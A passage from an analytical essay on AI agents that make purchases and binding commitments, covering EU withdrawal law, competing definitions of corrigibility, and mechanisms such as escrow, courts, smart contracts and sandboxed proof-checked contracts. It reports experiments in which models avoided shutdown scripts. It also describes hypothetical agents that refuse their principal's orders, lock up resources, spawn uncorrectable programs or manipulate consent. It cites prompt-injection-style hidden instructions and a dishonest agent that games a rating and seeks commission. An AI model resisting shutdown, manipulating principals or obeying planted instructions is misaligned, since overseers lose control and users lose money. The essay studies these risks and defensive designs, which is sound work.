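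Consumers cannot waive the right in advance, so a shop cannot rely on an AI agent's promise that its user will keep the goods, even if the user would make that promise in return for a discount. The right does not apply to some purchases, including made-to-order goods, perishable goods and leisure events on a fixed date. The Court of Justice (2022) applied the leisure exception to tickets bought through an agency, provided that the organiser would bear the risk of the unsold place. A user whose agent buys the wrong concert tickets may therefore be unable to cancel the purchase.

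Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell to consumers through websites or apps have had to provide a prominent "withdrawal button", as De Smedt reports in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The consumer submits a withdrawal statement and then confirms it. According to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, the button must work on the website or app where the consumer made the contract, and consumers can still withdraw by email or with a form.

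Some countries were late to adopt the change, which comes from *Directive (EU) 2023/2673*. Member states have to write a directive into national law, and until they do, consumers generally cannot enforce it against a private shop. In January 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 21 member states that had not reported fully adopting the directive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026). Ireland published its regulations on 3 July, two weeks after the start date, according to A&L Goodbody's *European Union (Distance Contracts for Financial Services) Regulations 2026 signed into law*.

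The *Eisenberger* case gives some guidance on purchases by AI agents, although the agent in it was an architect. JK, a civil servant in Berlin, hired the architect to plan two new floors on her building. The architect wrote the specifications, found a scaffolding company and drafted the contract, which the company signed without changes. It did not mention a right to withdraw. JK paid about €96,000 and had the use of the scaffolding for most of 2021. In December, as the work was finishing, she withdrew and asked for a full refund. The company sued for another €101,000, but the first German court rejected its claim and ordered it to refund JK in full.

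The Court of Justice held that professional help does not stop someone from being a consumer, and does not affect whether a contract counts as a distance contract. By the same reasoning, a person whose AI assistant orders a washing machine from a shop's website should still have the right to withdraw. But the right exists only if the trader has an organised system for selling at a distance and used it for the contract. The court doubted that JK's contract qualified, since her own side had drafted it and emailed it to the company. An AI agent that writes a contract and emails it to a local builder might therefore leave its user without that right.

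The court also allowed traders to object to an abusive withdrawal. A withdrawal is abusive only if it goes against the purpose of the rules, which is to keep consumers informed and secure, and the consumer intended to gain an improper advantage, for instance by waiting until the work was done to get it for nothing. The judges left it to the Berlin court to decide whether JK had done this. Intention would be harder to establish with an AI agent. An assistant told to save money might learn to hire equipment and withdraw after using it, without its user knowing.

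For services, the 14-day withdrawal period starts when the parties make the contract, so a user whose AI agent signs them up without telling them may miss the deadline. The trader must tell consumers about their right to withdraw. If a court decided that showing this information to an AI agent was not enough, the consumer would have another 12 months to withdraw.

The European Law Institute's 2025 model rules would give consumers more control before a purchase. Suppliers of digital assistants would have to let consumers confirm purchases, object to them, or opt out entirely (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). Consumers would also bear less responsibility when an assistant behaved in ways nobody could reasonably expect. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this would be fair to traders. A shop might lose little if it can resell a returned washing machine,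 but a scaffolding company cannot undo months of use.

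## Is an AI agent still corrigible if its principal cannot override its commitment?

The buyer of the warehouse can order its agent to stop and still owe the seller 520,000, because the debt does not depend on the agent's obedience. An AI developer could try to build an agent that keeps the promise even when the buyer orders it not to, something agency law does not offer. The seller would have good reason to rely on such an agent, but the agent would be ignoring its principal, which is what corrigibility researchers try to prevent.

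### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. In their sense, a corrigible AI system goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, although a goal-directed system usually has reasons to resist them. A system that is trying to buy a warehouse, for example, will fail if someone switches it off first. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists what Soares and colleagues asked of a corrigible system:

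- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly in a 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*. Christiano wants AI systems that help their users find and correct the AI's mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions, acquire resources, and "remain in effective control of" those resources. An agent that has locked the buyer's money away might still obey the off switch, but the buyer would no longer control the money. Every purchase gives up control of some money, so the sensible reading is that the buyer should decide which resources to give up.

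Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the 2015 requirements more narrowly, in terms of a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when asked, and it must not stop people from pressing the button or try to get it pressed. Any other agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the original agent pursues its ordinary goal.

Nayebi gives the agent five objectives to produce this behaviour. In order of priority, it should wait for the human's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off future options and do its task well. To measure how far an action closes off options, the agent considers several things people might later want and estimates, from 0 to 1, how achievable each is before and after the action. The average change is the penalty for that action.

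Suppose the list for the warehouse has three items: buying this building, buying a different one, and paying more than 520,000 for this one. The figures are illustrative. An irrevocable ceiling lowers the last item from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 0.9/3 = 0.3. An ordinary offer, which the buyer could raise later with some embarrassment, might lower it to 0.84, for a penalty of 0.02. Nayebi sets the weights so that avoiding the penalty matters more than any gain from the task. Left to itself, the agent would therefore choose the ordinary offer even if the irrevocable one would save the buyer 30,000.

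Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can leave its user worse off on average, and that an agent that benefits its user can be incorrigible. So if a seller charges more because it knows the buyer can overrule the agent, that doesn't make the agent less corrigible.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) develops this approach into a research plan. The system aims solely to empower its principal to guide and correct it, and it asks for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. As an example of incorrigible behavior, Potham and Harms describe an AI that is told to make a factory more efficient and raises the operating temperature without asking. The machines break down a week later.

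In another example, a principal tells the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns that nobody could correct the mistake and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but it obeys when the principal insists. Potham and Harms count this as corrigible because they are describing deference to a principal rather than good morals. By the same reasoning, their agent would warn the buyer before making an irrevocable offer, but make it if the buyer insisted.

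These definitions lead to different conclusions about the warehouse. Suppose only the agent can sign, and it obeys an order to shut down but not an order to pay more than 520,000. The ceiling still holds after a shutdown, because nobody is left who can pay more. The agent therefore passes a test that covers only shutdown but fails the broader test from 2015, because it resists the buyer's attempt to change its instructions.

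If the agent has promised to release the 520,000 but has not yet done so, shutting it down breaks the promise. An agent that always allows itself to be shut down therefore cannot guarantee a promise that requires further action from it, although it can still hold firm to a demand.

Thorstad suggests that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances. Arguments about existential risk depend on whether people can shut a system down when its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. An agent that refused to pay more than 520,000 for a warehouse could still allow shutdown in those cases. But it would have to distinguish a potential catastrophe from a case like the warehouse purchase, and people usually want to overrule a system because they doubt its judgement.

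### Wei Dai's objection

One hope for AI systems is that they will cooperate better than people do because they can be more transparent. A seller cannot look inside the buyer's head, but the seller's AI might be able to inspect the buyer's AI. In a comment on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether corrigibility would defeat this hope. With one implicit step filled in (the third), the argument is:

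1. If an AI system is corrigible, humans ultimately control the resources it uses.
2. Those humans can therefore override any binding commitment it makes.
3. Anyone who relies on the commitment is relying on those humans not to override it.
4. So another AI cannot trust the system more than it trusts the system's user or operator.

If Dai is right, transparency does not help much, because the seller's AI could read all the code of the buyer's AI and learn only that it does what the buyer tells it.

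The conclusion allows only a seller who trusts the buyer to trust the buyer's AI. The second step also holds only while there is still something to override. Once the AI has paid the seller 520,000, the buyer can order it to take the money back, but the AI may be unable to.

The conclusion is too strong if trust includes trusting someone to remember. In the newspaper example, Jane doubted Fred's promise because he was absent-minded. Suppose Fred forgets on 30 evenings in 100 and deliberately changes his mind on another 5. Jane gets her paper on 65 evenings if she relies on Fred, and on 95 if a perfectly obedient AI assistant orders it for him. She can trust the assistant more than she trusts Fred, even though Fred can overrule it at any time.

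Dai's argument is about cases where the principal wants to break the promise. For many everyday promises, these cases matter less than forgetfulness and confusion, and a corrigible assistant makes the promises more reliable. But a seller who hears "520,000 is final" expects the buyer to prefer paying 550,000 to losing the building, and an obedient agent does nothing to change that. The objection is therefore strongest for demands and threats.

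### An assistant that will not take the order back

Nisan's short story *April 15, 2040* shows what an AI system might do instead. On the day taxes are due, a man asks his AI assistant about his return. In earlier years the assistant found clever ways to reduce his bill. This year it warns that evasion may be impossible, because the tax authority, which can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, has proposed a deal.

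Taxpayers would agree not to commit fraud. In return, the authority would not prosecute past fraud and Congress would keep tax rates reasonable. The deal would take effect if 90% of the taxpayers in each bracket signed.

The man first asks to be among the 10% who don't sign. The assistant agrees to try, but puts the odds at only 10%, because the assistants are negotiating under a protocol that gives the cleverer ones no advantage. He then suggests signing and cheating anyway. The assistant explains that it can sign only by committing never to break the agreement, "not even if you order me to", and that its signature will be an airtight proof of this. Finally, he asks about signing and then using a different assistant for his taxes. That wouldn't work either, because the assistant has to attach a signed copy of this year's return. The man gives in and tells it to sign.

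Nisan regards this as a happy story because the deal is fair and leaves everyone better off. A reader commented that it also illustrates the conflict between corrigibility and cooperation, since even an assistant that starts out corrigible has to give up its corrigibility to sign the deal. Another commenter replied that they were very nervous about making an exception to an assistant's corrigibility, and thought people should make hard commitments only after long, careful thought.

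The authority cannot detect AI-assisted fraud, so it needs the assistant's vow as assurance that the return was prepared honestly even if the man ordered cheating. Once the authority has the honest return, the man can no longer file a different one unnoticed, whatever he orders. The assistant therefore needs to resist his orders about this year's taxes only until it has attached the return. The vow is weak protection for next year's taxes, because he could switch to another assistant before this one prepares anything.

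It is also unclear what an airtight proof of "never" would look like. Nayebi shows that no procedure can determine, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nor can any procedure determine, for every agent, whether it will ever break a promise. But a developer can design an agent to be easy to check, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Cryptographic methods could let the authority verify the result without seeing the assistant's inner workings. A proof that covers one tax return is therefore more plausible than one that covers everything the assistant will ever do.

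Another commenter on the story suggested making assistants corrigible except when their users order them to break the law. That would cover the man's tax fraud without any special vow. The commenter worried that this could give too much power to whoever makes the laws, and that people could trick an assistant into believing it was in another country. The exception also would not help the warehouse, since a buyer can legally raise its offer.

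### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Dai that the problem of how to delegate to an AI system is getting mixed up with the problem of how to make binding commitments. If people have any way to bind themselves, they can do that first and then delegate to an AI that is probably corrigible, so the AI does not have to be what binds them.

In the warehouse example, the buyer could sign an enforceable agreement before the talks to pay its lender 90,000 if it pays more than 520,000 for the building. It then appoints a fully corrigible AI agent. If the seller asks for 550,000, the agent would pay if the buyer ordered it to, but the buyer has no reason to give that order because the payment to the lender would exceed its gain from the purchase. The seller needs to examine the agreement and be satisfied that the lender will not waive it, but does not need to know anything about the AI.

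This answers Dai's objection wherever such a mechanism exists. The third step of the argument remains true, since the seller still relies on the buyer not to override the agent, but the seller now has a good reason to rely on the buyer. Contract law already provides such a reason for most ordinary promises.

The reply does not explain where the mechanism comes from. Dai hoped that transparent AI systems would give people a new way to bind themselves where existing ways fail. Two rival governments, for example, may have no court that both accept. If the governments could already bind themselves, they could delegate to corrigible AI systems without further difficulty, but then the AI systems would not have solved their problem.

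The parties could ask a third AI system to enforce the agreement. Christiano concedes that such a "treaty AI" could not be corrigible by either side, and finds it a bit scary for that reason. He often imagines a judiciary that could correct it, but admits that constructing the judiciary raises the same questions. As McCallum argued about central banks, this kind of solution may only relocate the problem. That might still be an improvement if the new location is safer. A single enforcement system with one narrow job would be easier to study than millions of assistants that have each learned to disobey their users in some respect.

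Binding the user may also not be enough, because the company that operates the AI, or the developer that trained it, might be able to change its instructions too. If the buyer only promised not to interfere with its agent, the operator would still be free to interfere. The forfeit to the lender avoids this problem because it depends on what the buyer pays, regardless of who gave the order.

Guarantees are also difficult to provide at scale, because an AI agent may make thousands of small promises a day and its user cannot arrange a separate guarantee for each. A standing deposit could cover many promises, but only a limited number at once. If breaking each promise would save the user 100, a deposit of 10,000 can deter the user from breaking at most 100 at the same time. Each new counterparty would therefore need to know how many other promises the deposit already backs.

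### When Monday's order conflicts with Tuesday's

Christiano's reply lets the agent follow the buyer's latest order. It seems obvious that a corrigible agent should do this, but explaining why is hard. A principal might tell an agent on Monday to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. Harms (2024), in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, asks why Tuesday's order should take priority, since the agent should also respect orders from the day before.

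An agent that obeyed only the principal as they are now would never do anything, because every order takes time to arrive. *A structural similarity between two open corrigibility questions* compares the principal to a team whose members give orders at different times. An agent told on Monday to keep the house clean all week and on Tuesday to cook dinner is following orders from two members of the team at once.

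The principal's greater knowledge by Tuesday is a weak reason for Tuesday's order to win. People also forget things, and a student on holiday can still give orders about subjects they knew better during term. The same reasoning would also let the agent refuse today's order because the principal will know more tomorrow. Nor should the agent follow its own estimate of what the principal really wants, because it could then disregard the principal's words whenever it thought it knew better.

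A better explanation is that Tuesday's order corrects Monday's. If the agent kept buying apples, the principal would have lost the ability to change what it does. A comparison of five possible rules shows that the principal can keep this ability even if the newest order doesn't immediately override the older one.

| Rule for weighing orders | What the agent buys | Can the principal correct it? |
|---|---|---|
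| Each order outranks all earlier ones | Oranges from Tuesday | Yes, at once |
| The same, but each order takes effect after a delay | Apples until the delay ends, then oranges | Yes, unless the delay is very long |
| Orders given 24 hours ago outrank all others | Apples on Tuesday, oranges on Wednesday | Yes, a day late |
| All orders count equally, whenever given | Whichever fruit has more orders behind it | Less and less easily |
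| Each order outranks all later ones | Apples for ever | No |

Counting all orders equally would make the agent slow to correct. A principal who had asked for apples on 364 days would have to ask for oranges 365 times before the agent changed its purchases. The third rule is tolerable because its 24-hour period moves forward with the calendar. If the agent always gave priority to orders from one fixed Monday, nobody could ever correct it.

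A delay is useful for bargaining, as in Schelling's example of the board of directors. Suppose the buyer's AI agent acts on new price instructions only after five days, and its offer of 520,000 expires after three. If the seller can verify the delay and knows that the buyer cannot sign for itself, the seller has good reason to believe the price is final. The agent can still stop immediately when ordered to, because stopping does not raise the price. The buyer has to wait only five days to change anything else.

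The same arrangement works less well for promises. If the buyer orders the agent to stop before it has paid, the seller doesn't get the money. If the delay also covers orders to stop, the buyer must wait five days to halt an agent that is making an expensive mistake, and the agent can send thousands of messages a minute in that time.

Orders from a group need another rule. In an example from *A structural similarity*, five people vote in turn, and the first four choose A and the last chooses B. An agent that treated each vote as a new order would do B, although it would have done A if the same people had voted in reverse. The agent should treat the votes as one decision. If the buyer is a company and its agent follows whichever director spoke last, the seller can undo the agent's commitment by persuading the director who is most willing to give in.

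It is an open question whether an order can bind the agent to ignore later orders. Harms thinks that a corrigible agent should ultimately obey orders that make it less corrigible. The buyer would then be using what Hart called a self-embracing power, because it would be using its control to give up that control. Having obeyed the order, the agent would no longer be corrigible on the matter the order covered.

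Two of Potham and Harms's examples seem to conflict. In one, a principal tells the agent to treat a friend called Harry as a second principal. The agent warns that this seems a very bad idea, then obeys. In the other, an agent with several principals refuses an order to stop listening to one of them, because that person would consider the change a mistake and could no longer correct it. The agent will stop listening to a principal only if all the principals agree.

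An order to ignore tomorrow's orders could fit either example. If the buyer is the same principal on both days, the agent should warn the buyer and obey, as it did with Harry. If Monday's buyer and Tuesday's buyer are more like two members of a team, the agent should refuse, because Monday's buyer is trying to exclude a member who has not had a chance to object. The team comparison goes too far if it rules out every lasting decision, since all contracts restrict what people can do later. But the comparison does give a reason to treat "sell my old car and don't let me change my mind" differently from "never listen to me again".

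AI systems have sometimes given priority to an earlier instruction without anyone intending it. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

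Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once they were told how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that the results do not show that AI systems would resist shutdown in dangerous situations. The results do not help a counterparty either, because a seller cannot rely on an agent's resistance to shutdown if the buyer can remove it by rewording an instruction.

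### Refusing an order and being unable to undo

An agent can prevent its principal from reversing a decision without disobeying. Suppose the buyer tells a human assistant to post a letter, then asks for it back an hour later. An assistant who has already posted it cannot return it, but one who still has it and refuses to return it is disobeying. The letter arrives in both cases, but only the disobedient assistant is out of the buyer's control.

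The table shows how three AI agents would respond if the buyer changed its mind about the warehouse. The agent in the middle row has already taken an irreversible step on the buyer's instructions. In the demand case, it has signed the agreement to pay the lender 90,000 if the price exceeds 520,000, and in the promise case, it has paid the seller.

| The agent | The buyer orders it to pay 550,000 | The buyer orders it not to pay the promised 520,000 | Can the buyer still correct the agent? |
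|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and has done nothing irreversible | It pays, so the ceiling was worth little | It doesn't pay, and the seller has to sue | Yes |
| Obeys but has taken an irreversible step | It pays, and the buyer owes the lender 90,000 | It cannot comply, because the seller has the money | Yes, in everything it does next |
| Refuses | It doesn't pay, so the ceiling holds unless the buyer can pay another way | It pays the seller | No, as far as this sale is concerned |

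The agent in the middle row gives the seller nearly everything that the agent in the last row would, and the buyer can still switch it off, retrain it or give it other work. Dai's objection is weak against this agent because the seller doesn't depend on its future conduct. This is a reason to prefer commitments made through completed acts, such as a payment into escrow, over those that depend on an AI system's determination to disobey.

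The difference is not always clear, because an agent could obey every order and still leave its principal powerless by making sure the orders have no effect. It might lock up all of the buyer's money for ten years and then accept any instruction about how to spend it. A test of obedience alone would miss this problem. Christiano's concern with control of resources would cover it, as would Nayebi's penalty for closing off options.

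The agent might also hand the decision to someone else, as Bob did in Schelling's game. If it creates a second program that will refuse to pay more than 520,000, it breaks the rule that any agents it creates must respect shutdown commands, even if it still obeys the buyer itself. The second program would go on making decisions that nobody could correct. A bank transfer does not break this rule, because it is over once the bank has made it.

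The middle agent is corrigible if the buyer understood the irreversible step and chose it, because the agent was then carrying out an instruction. If the agent took the step on its own initiative because it expected the buyer's resolve to weaken, it is not corrigible, even if it never disobeys an order, because it has protected its plan from correction.

A principal sometimes gives an order when the agent is halfway through a task. Potham and Harms give the example of an agent that is painting a car when its principal tells it to shut down. The agent starts to put the brushes away while asking whether to stop immediately or tidy up first, and they count this as corrigible. An agent that has paid half the price of the warehouse could similarly ask whether the buyer wants it to finish, since stopping there might be the worst outcome for both sides. But the buyer has to make the final decision,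 because otherwise the agent could use the question to refuse the order.

### When the commitment was a mistake

So far the buyer has only changed its mind. Suppose instead that the agent overlooked a survey showing that the warehouse needs 150,000 of repairs. The building is therefore worth only 450,000 to the buyer, but the agent has committed the buyer to pay 520,000. The main purpose of corrigibility is to fix errors like this.

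An obedient agent that has already paid has cost the buyer 70,000, a serious but limited loss, and the buyer can stop the agent from making it worse. An agent that refuses all orders about the purchase might go on to hire builders and sign insurance contracts. If the seller offered to cancel the sale for 30,000, the buyer might want to accept, but a badly designed agent could ignore the buyer's instruction to do so. A commitment to the seller should at least end when the seller releases the buyer.

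The buyer could be allowed to override the agent only if the commitment was a mistake, but someone would have to decide what counts as a mistake. If the buyer decides, the seller should expect it to call every offer it regrets a mistake, so the commitment is worth no more than before. If the agent decides, the flaw that caused the error may also prevent the agent from recognising it. For example, an agent that misread the survey may misread it again. An outsider could decide, but like Christiano's reply, this needs an institution that both sides trust.

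The exception works better for errors that both sides can see. If the agent withdraws an offer with an obvious misplaced digit, the seller loses nothing it could reasonably have counted on. The overlooked survey is a harder case, because the seller may have assumed that the buyer had read it and had other plans for the building.

Manipulation by the counterparty gives the buyer a stronger reason to want an override. Suppose the seller's hidden instruction from the earlier example works, and the agent commits the buyer to 580,000. If the agent then refuses to let the buyer override it, it helps the seller benefit from the manipulation. Agents that nobody can overrule would also be attractive targets, because an attacker would need to deceive them only once. With an obedient agent, the buyer can stop the payment if the buyer notices the manipulation in time. Once the money is gone, the loss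 depends on how much the buyer had allowed the agent to spend irrevocably.

The agent may also have manipulated the principal into agreeing. In *April 15, 2040*, the assistant tells the man that his signature will probably make all the difference. He cannot check this, and the assistants have already done most of the negotiating by the time he hears about the deal. He has made an informed choice if the prediction is honest. But if the assistant exaggerated to get his consent, its vow to ignore his later orders rests on a decision he did not really make, and the vow prevents him from undoing that decision when he finds out.

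The ban on manipulation in the 2015 definition is therefore most important before an agent makes an irrevocable commitment. A rule against lying is not enough, because Nayebi's agent satisfies its truthfulness objective if every sentence it utters is true. It could tell the buyer that final offers often improve the price and leave out that the survey has not arrived. Christiano wants users to stay informed and avoid unpleasant surprises. That standard would rule out the omission, but it is much harder to turn into a formula.

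Christiano's optimism about corrigibility also depends on being able to fix mistakes later. He argues that developers do not need to get an AI system's values exactly right at the start, because a system that is corrigible enough will help people improve it and aim for successors that serve them better, so small errors tend to shrink. But a commitment that the system made while it still had those errors does not improve with it. If the commitment is a 90,000 forfeit, the buyer can pay it and move on with a better agent. But if the system has vowed to ignore the buyer, the buyer may no longer be able to correct the part of it that most needs correcting.

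## Which arrangements let others rely on an agent that can still be corrected?

Wei Dai's objection applies to counterparties who depend on what a corrigible agent will do later. The natural response is to let them depend on something else, such as a locked account, a court or a program that checks the agent's actions. For each arrangement, it helps to ask what it binds, who can still stop it, what the counterparty has to trust and how it can fail. Most can make the buyer's promise to pay 520,000 firmer, but few can do the same for its commitment to pay no more than that.

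### Escrow and very short commitments

Two simple proposals come from a comment on *April 15, 2040*, the story about the tax return. The first is to put resources in "a dumb incorrigible box" that releases them under certain conditions. This is escrow, as in a house sale, where a third party holds the buyer's money and pays the seller once the seller hands over the deed. Here the third party is a simple mechanism that no one can override.

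The agent can be corrigible even though the box is not, because the deposit stays in the box even if the buyer shuts the agent down. The seller has to trust the box and the rule for opening it, which are much easier to inspect than an AI model. The box is also fairly safe because it makes no plans and nobody can lose more through it than they put in.

A box this simple can handle only simple conditions, such as whether a date has passed or a land register shows a new owner. It can't check whether a roof is sound. If the rule is to pay when a surveyor approves the building, the seller has a reason to bribe the surveyor, and the box will pay even if the report is false. Escrow also ties up money. A buyer who bids 500,000 for each of ten buildings would have to deposit 5 million, even if it wanted only one.

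The second proposal is to let an agent ignore orders while it completes a single action, such as a purchase. Computer scientists call an action *atomic* if it happens either completely or not at all. Suppose an agent buys a software licence and takes no instructions for the two seconds it takes to exchange the money for the licence key. The user can cancel the purchase before those two seconds and give the agent any order after them. The shop has to trust only that the exchange is atomic.

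Short commitments can add up to a long one. An agent that started a new two-second commitment as soon as the last one ended could never be corrected, so the arrangement needs gaps in which orders take effect, as well as a limit on how much the agent can commit at a time. Short commitments also don't help with deals that take longer. The final exchange of money for the deed to the warehouse could be atomic, but a seller who needs a month to move out wants some assurance during that month.

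### Overrides that need everyone's consent

Another comment on the story suggests keeping the AI corrigible but allowing an override only if all the human parties to the agreement consent. The reasoning is that corrigibility matters mainly for correcting catastrophic errors, and if an AI were about to cause a disaster for everyone, the parties would presumably all agree to stop it.

Many errors hurt only one side. In the earlier example of the overlooked survey, the buyer loses 70,000 on the purchase, but the seller gains from it. The seller could demand most of the 70,000 for agreeing to cancel, and the agent would carry on with the purchase in the meantime.

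Joint consent is useless for a demand, because the seller would gladly agree to let the buyer pay more.

Consent also becomes harder to get as the number of parties grows. Nobody could get consent again from all the taxpayers in the story each time an assistant needed correcting.

A better version might separate stopping the AI from redirecting it. Any party could freeze it immediately, but all of them would have to agree before it could take new orders or return the money it holds. A freeze would give a buyer who had found a real error time to show it. A buyer who had only found a cheaper building would gain little, because its money would stay locked up. A rich buyer could still use a freeze to wear down a seller who was short of cash, so the freeze would need a time limit, and someone would have to decide what happened when it expired.

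### Courts and law-following agents

An enforcing AI that neither side can correct is less alarming if a court can correct it. The AI would apply the agreement immediately, and the court would hear complaints, reverse bad decisions and switch the AI off if necessary. This could work even if the court were slow and expensive, because it would deal only with disputes. If the AI handled 100,000 payments a month and the parties challenged one in a thousand, the court would have 100 cases a month.

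With a court, the buyer can get a mistake corrected without the seller's consent. The court can help only if the AI hasn't yet done anything irreversible, so large payments might have to wait a week. The seller has to trust the judges to be independent of the buyer, because whoever controls the judges controls the AI. A court also acts only when somebody complains, so it wouldn't stop the buyer from abandoning its ceiling and paying 550,000, since the seller benefits and nobody would sue.

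The law could also bind the agents directly. A *law-following AI* carries out its principal's instructions unless they are illegal. Suppose two AI developers, X and Y, agree to take common safety measures and split the profits from the advanced AI they hope to build. X has to worry that, by the time the profits arrive, Y's AI might create a second program that secretly earns money and sends it straight to Y's shareholders. X could then win in court and have nothing to collect. Y's AI might also corrupt the court.

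If both companies' agents follow the law, X can expect its legal rights to be worth something. The agreement could let a neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, examine how each company trains its agents. It could also require the agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, and forbid either company from using AI in a lawsuit unless the other has equal access to it.

The requirement to treat the agreement as binding matters because breaking a contract is usually not a crime. In Holmes's view, a buyer may always pay damages instead. A law-following agent might therefore help the buyer back out of the warehouse purchase and pay the seller 20,000 in damages, although it would refuse to hide the buyer's money. It also would not defend the ceiling, since raising an offer is legal.

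The principal can still shut down or retrain a law-following agent, which keeps the agent partly corrigible. But once the inspector had left, Y could retrain the agent to ignore the law. A government that uses such agents may also be able to change the law they follow, and Hobbes thought this power kept a sovereign from being bound.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. It carries out its terms automatically, and no single participant can alter it, so it can serve as an escrow with more elaborate conditions. Its programmers can include a switch to pause it, but the counterparty then has to trust whoever holds the switch.

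These programs have handled very large sums, so people have a strong reason to attack them. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) use that experience in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* to ask how well AI agents could rely on similar devices. One weak point is that the participant who decides the order in which the blockchain processes transactions can see what others have committed to, simulate the results, and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs.

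Sun and colleagues compare this to an auctioneer who adds a fake bid after seeing the real ones. Suppose the highest bidder wins the warehouse and pays the second-highest bid. The buyer bids 600,000 and its only rival bids 500,000, so the buyer should pay 500,000. If the auctioneer adds a fake bid of 599,000, the buyer pays 99,000 more. The auctioneer has exploited the buyer's commitment, even though the commitment worked as intended.

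A smart contract also depends on the information it receives, and the parties may misreport what has happened or flood the network so that a rival's message doesn't arrive. Even when the parties are honest, a binding deal can be very lopsided. In some experiments that Sun and colleagues cite, one AI agent learned to propose contracts that left the others almost none of the gain from cooperating.

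There are two main ways to assure a counterparty that an agent ran the program it promised to. The agent can supply a cryptographic proof, which in 2023 added 10 to 20 times the normal running time for a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Or others can watch for cheating and punish it, as most working systems did at the time. Punishment takes less computation, but it fails when a cheater can gain far more from a single act than it stands to lose. Sun and colleagues cite incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance, causing a loss of $20 million.

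### Proof-carrying contracts

A smart contract controls what happens on its blockchain, but an AI agent also sends emails, books hotels and handles documents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce agreements over such actions. The parties write a contract in a formal language, specifying conditions that must hold at every moment, the tools the agent may use, a goal, and the ways the contract can end.

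The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the *Airlock*, and the contract's tools are its only way to affect the outside world. Each action takes four steps:

1. The agent asks to use a tool, for example to book a particular hotel, and supplies a proof that this will not break any of the conditions.
2. The Airlock works out for itself the exact statement that the agent has to prove. If the agent could choose the statement, it might prove something easier.
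3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

The proof has to cover every result the tool might produce, as well as anything the agent cannot see. For a booking that costs *m* when the agent has already committed *s* out of a budget of 2,000 euros, this may only mean showing that

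s + m ≤ 2,000

where *m* includes any fees. Some proofs will be much harder, but the agent has to find them. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, just as it is easier to check a finished sudoku than to solve it. The Airlock therefore doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, or to know whether the agent is honest. Anyone can host the Airlock, because the parties can verify which software it is running before they sign.

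In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit the family to at most 2,000 euros including fees, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so the two sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and also holds the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow, separately from the travel budget.

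The agency's agent is rather dishonest and tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. It then books a hotel with a rating of 8 for 900 euros. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock blocks that as well.

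After the first booking, the agent has 1,100 euros left and could book the other two nights at 500 euros each. A fixed limit of 600 euros a night would also have protected the budget, but it would have ruled out this trip, which costs only 1,900 euros. The Airlock counts money as spent when it authorises a payment, before the bill arrives, so a hotel that charges late can't push the family over its budget as long as the payment company enforces the limit on each payment.

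The agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and the claim fails. Once the visa has arrived and all three nights are booked, the agent proves that it has met the goal, and the Airlock pays out the 300 euros without giving the family a chance to refuse. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock runs a control routine that ends the contract and refunds the escrow if the consulate refuses the visa or if 30 days have passed since signing.

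| What happens | The 300 euros in escrow | The travel budget |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa | Go to the agency | The family pays for the bookings |
| The consulate refuses the visa | Return to the family | The family may already owe up to 2,000 euros |
| Thirty days pass first | Return to the family | The family may already owe up to 2,000 euros |
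| The family changes its mind on day 10 | Stay in the Airlock | The agent can go on booking |

The refund covers only the escrow. If the visa falls through after the agent has booked all three nights, the family could be left with a 1,900-euro hotel bill. A careful family would add a condition that the agent may book only refundable rooms until the visa arrives.

### What the client can still stop

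The family's change of mind is the case that matters most for corrigibility. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a standard contract can end in only three ways. It may never start because its starting conditions do not hold, the agent may prove its goal, or the control routine may find one of the agreed grounds for termination. They describe no way for a client to cancel or amend a contract that is already running.

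A client who could cancel for free could wait until the agency had arranged everything, then cancel and keep the fee. But with no right to cancel, the family couldn't stop the agency's agent from booking hotels, even if one of the children fell ill on day 10.

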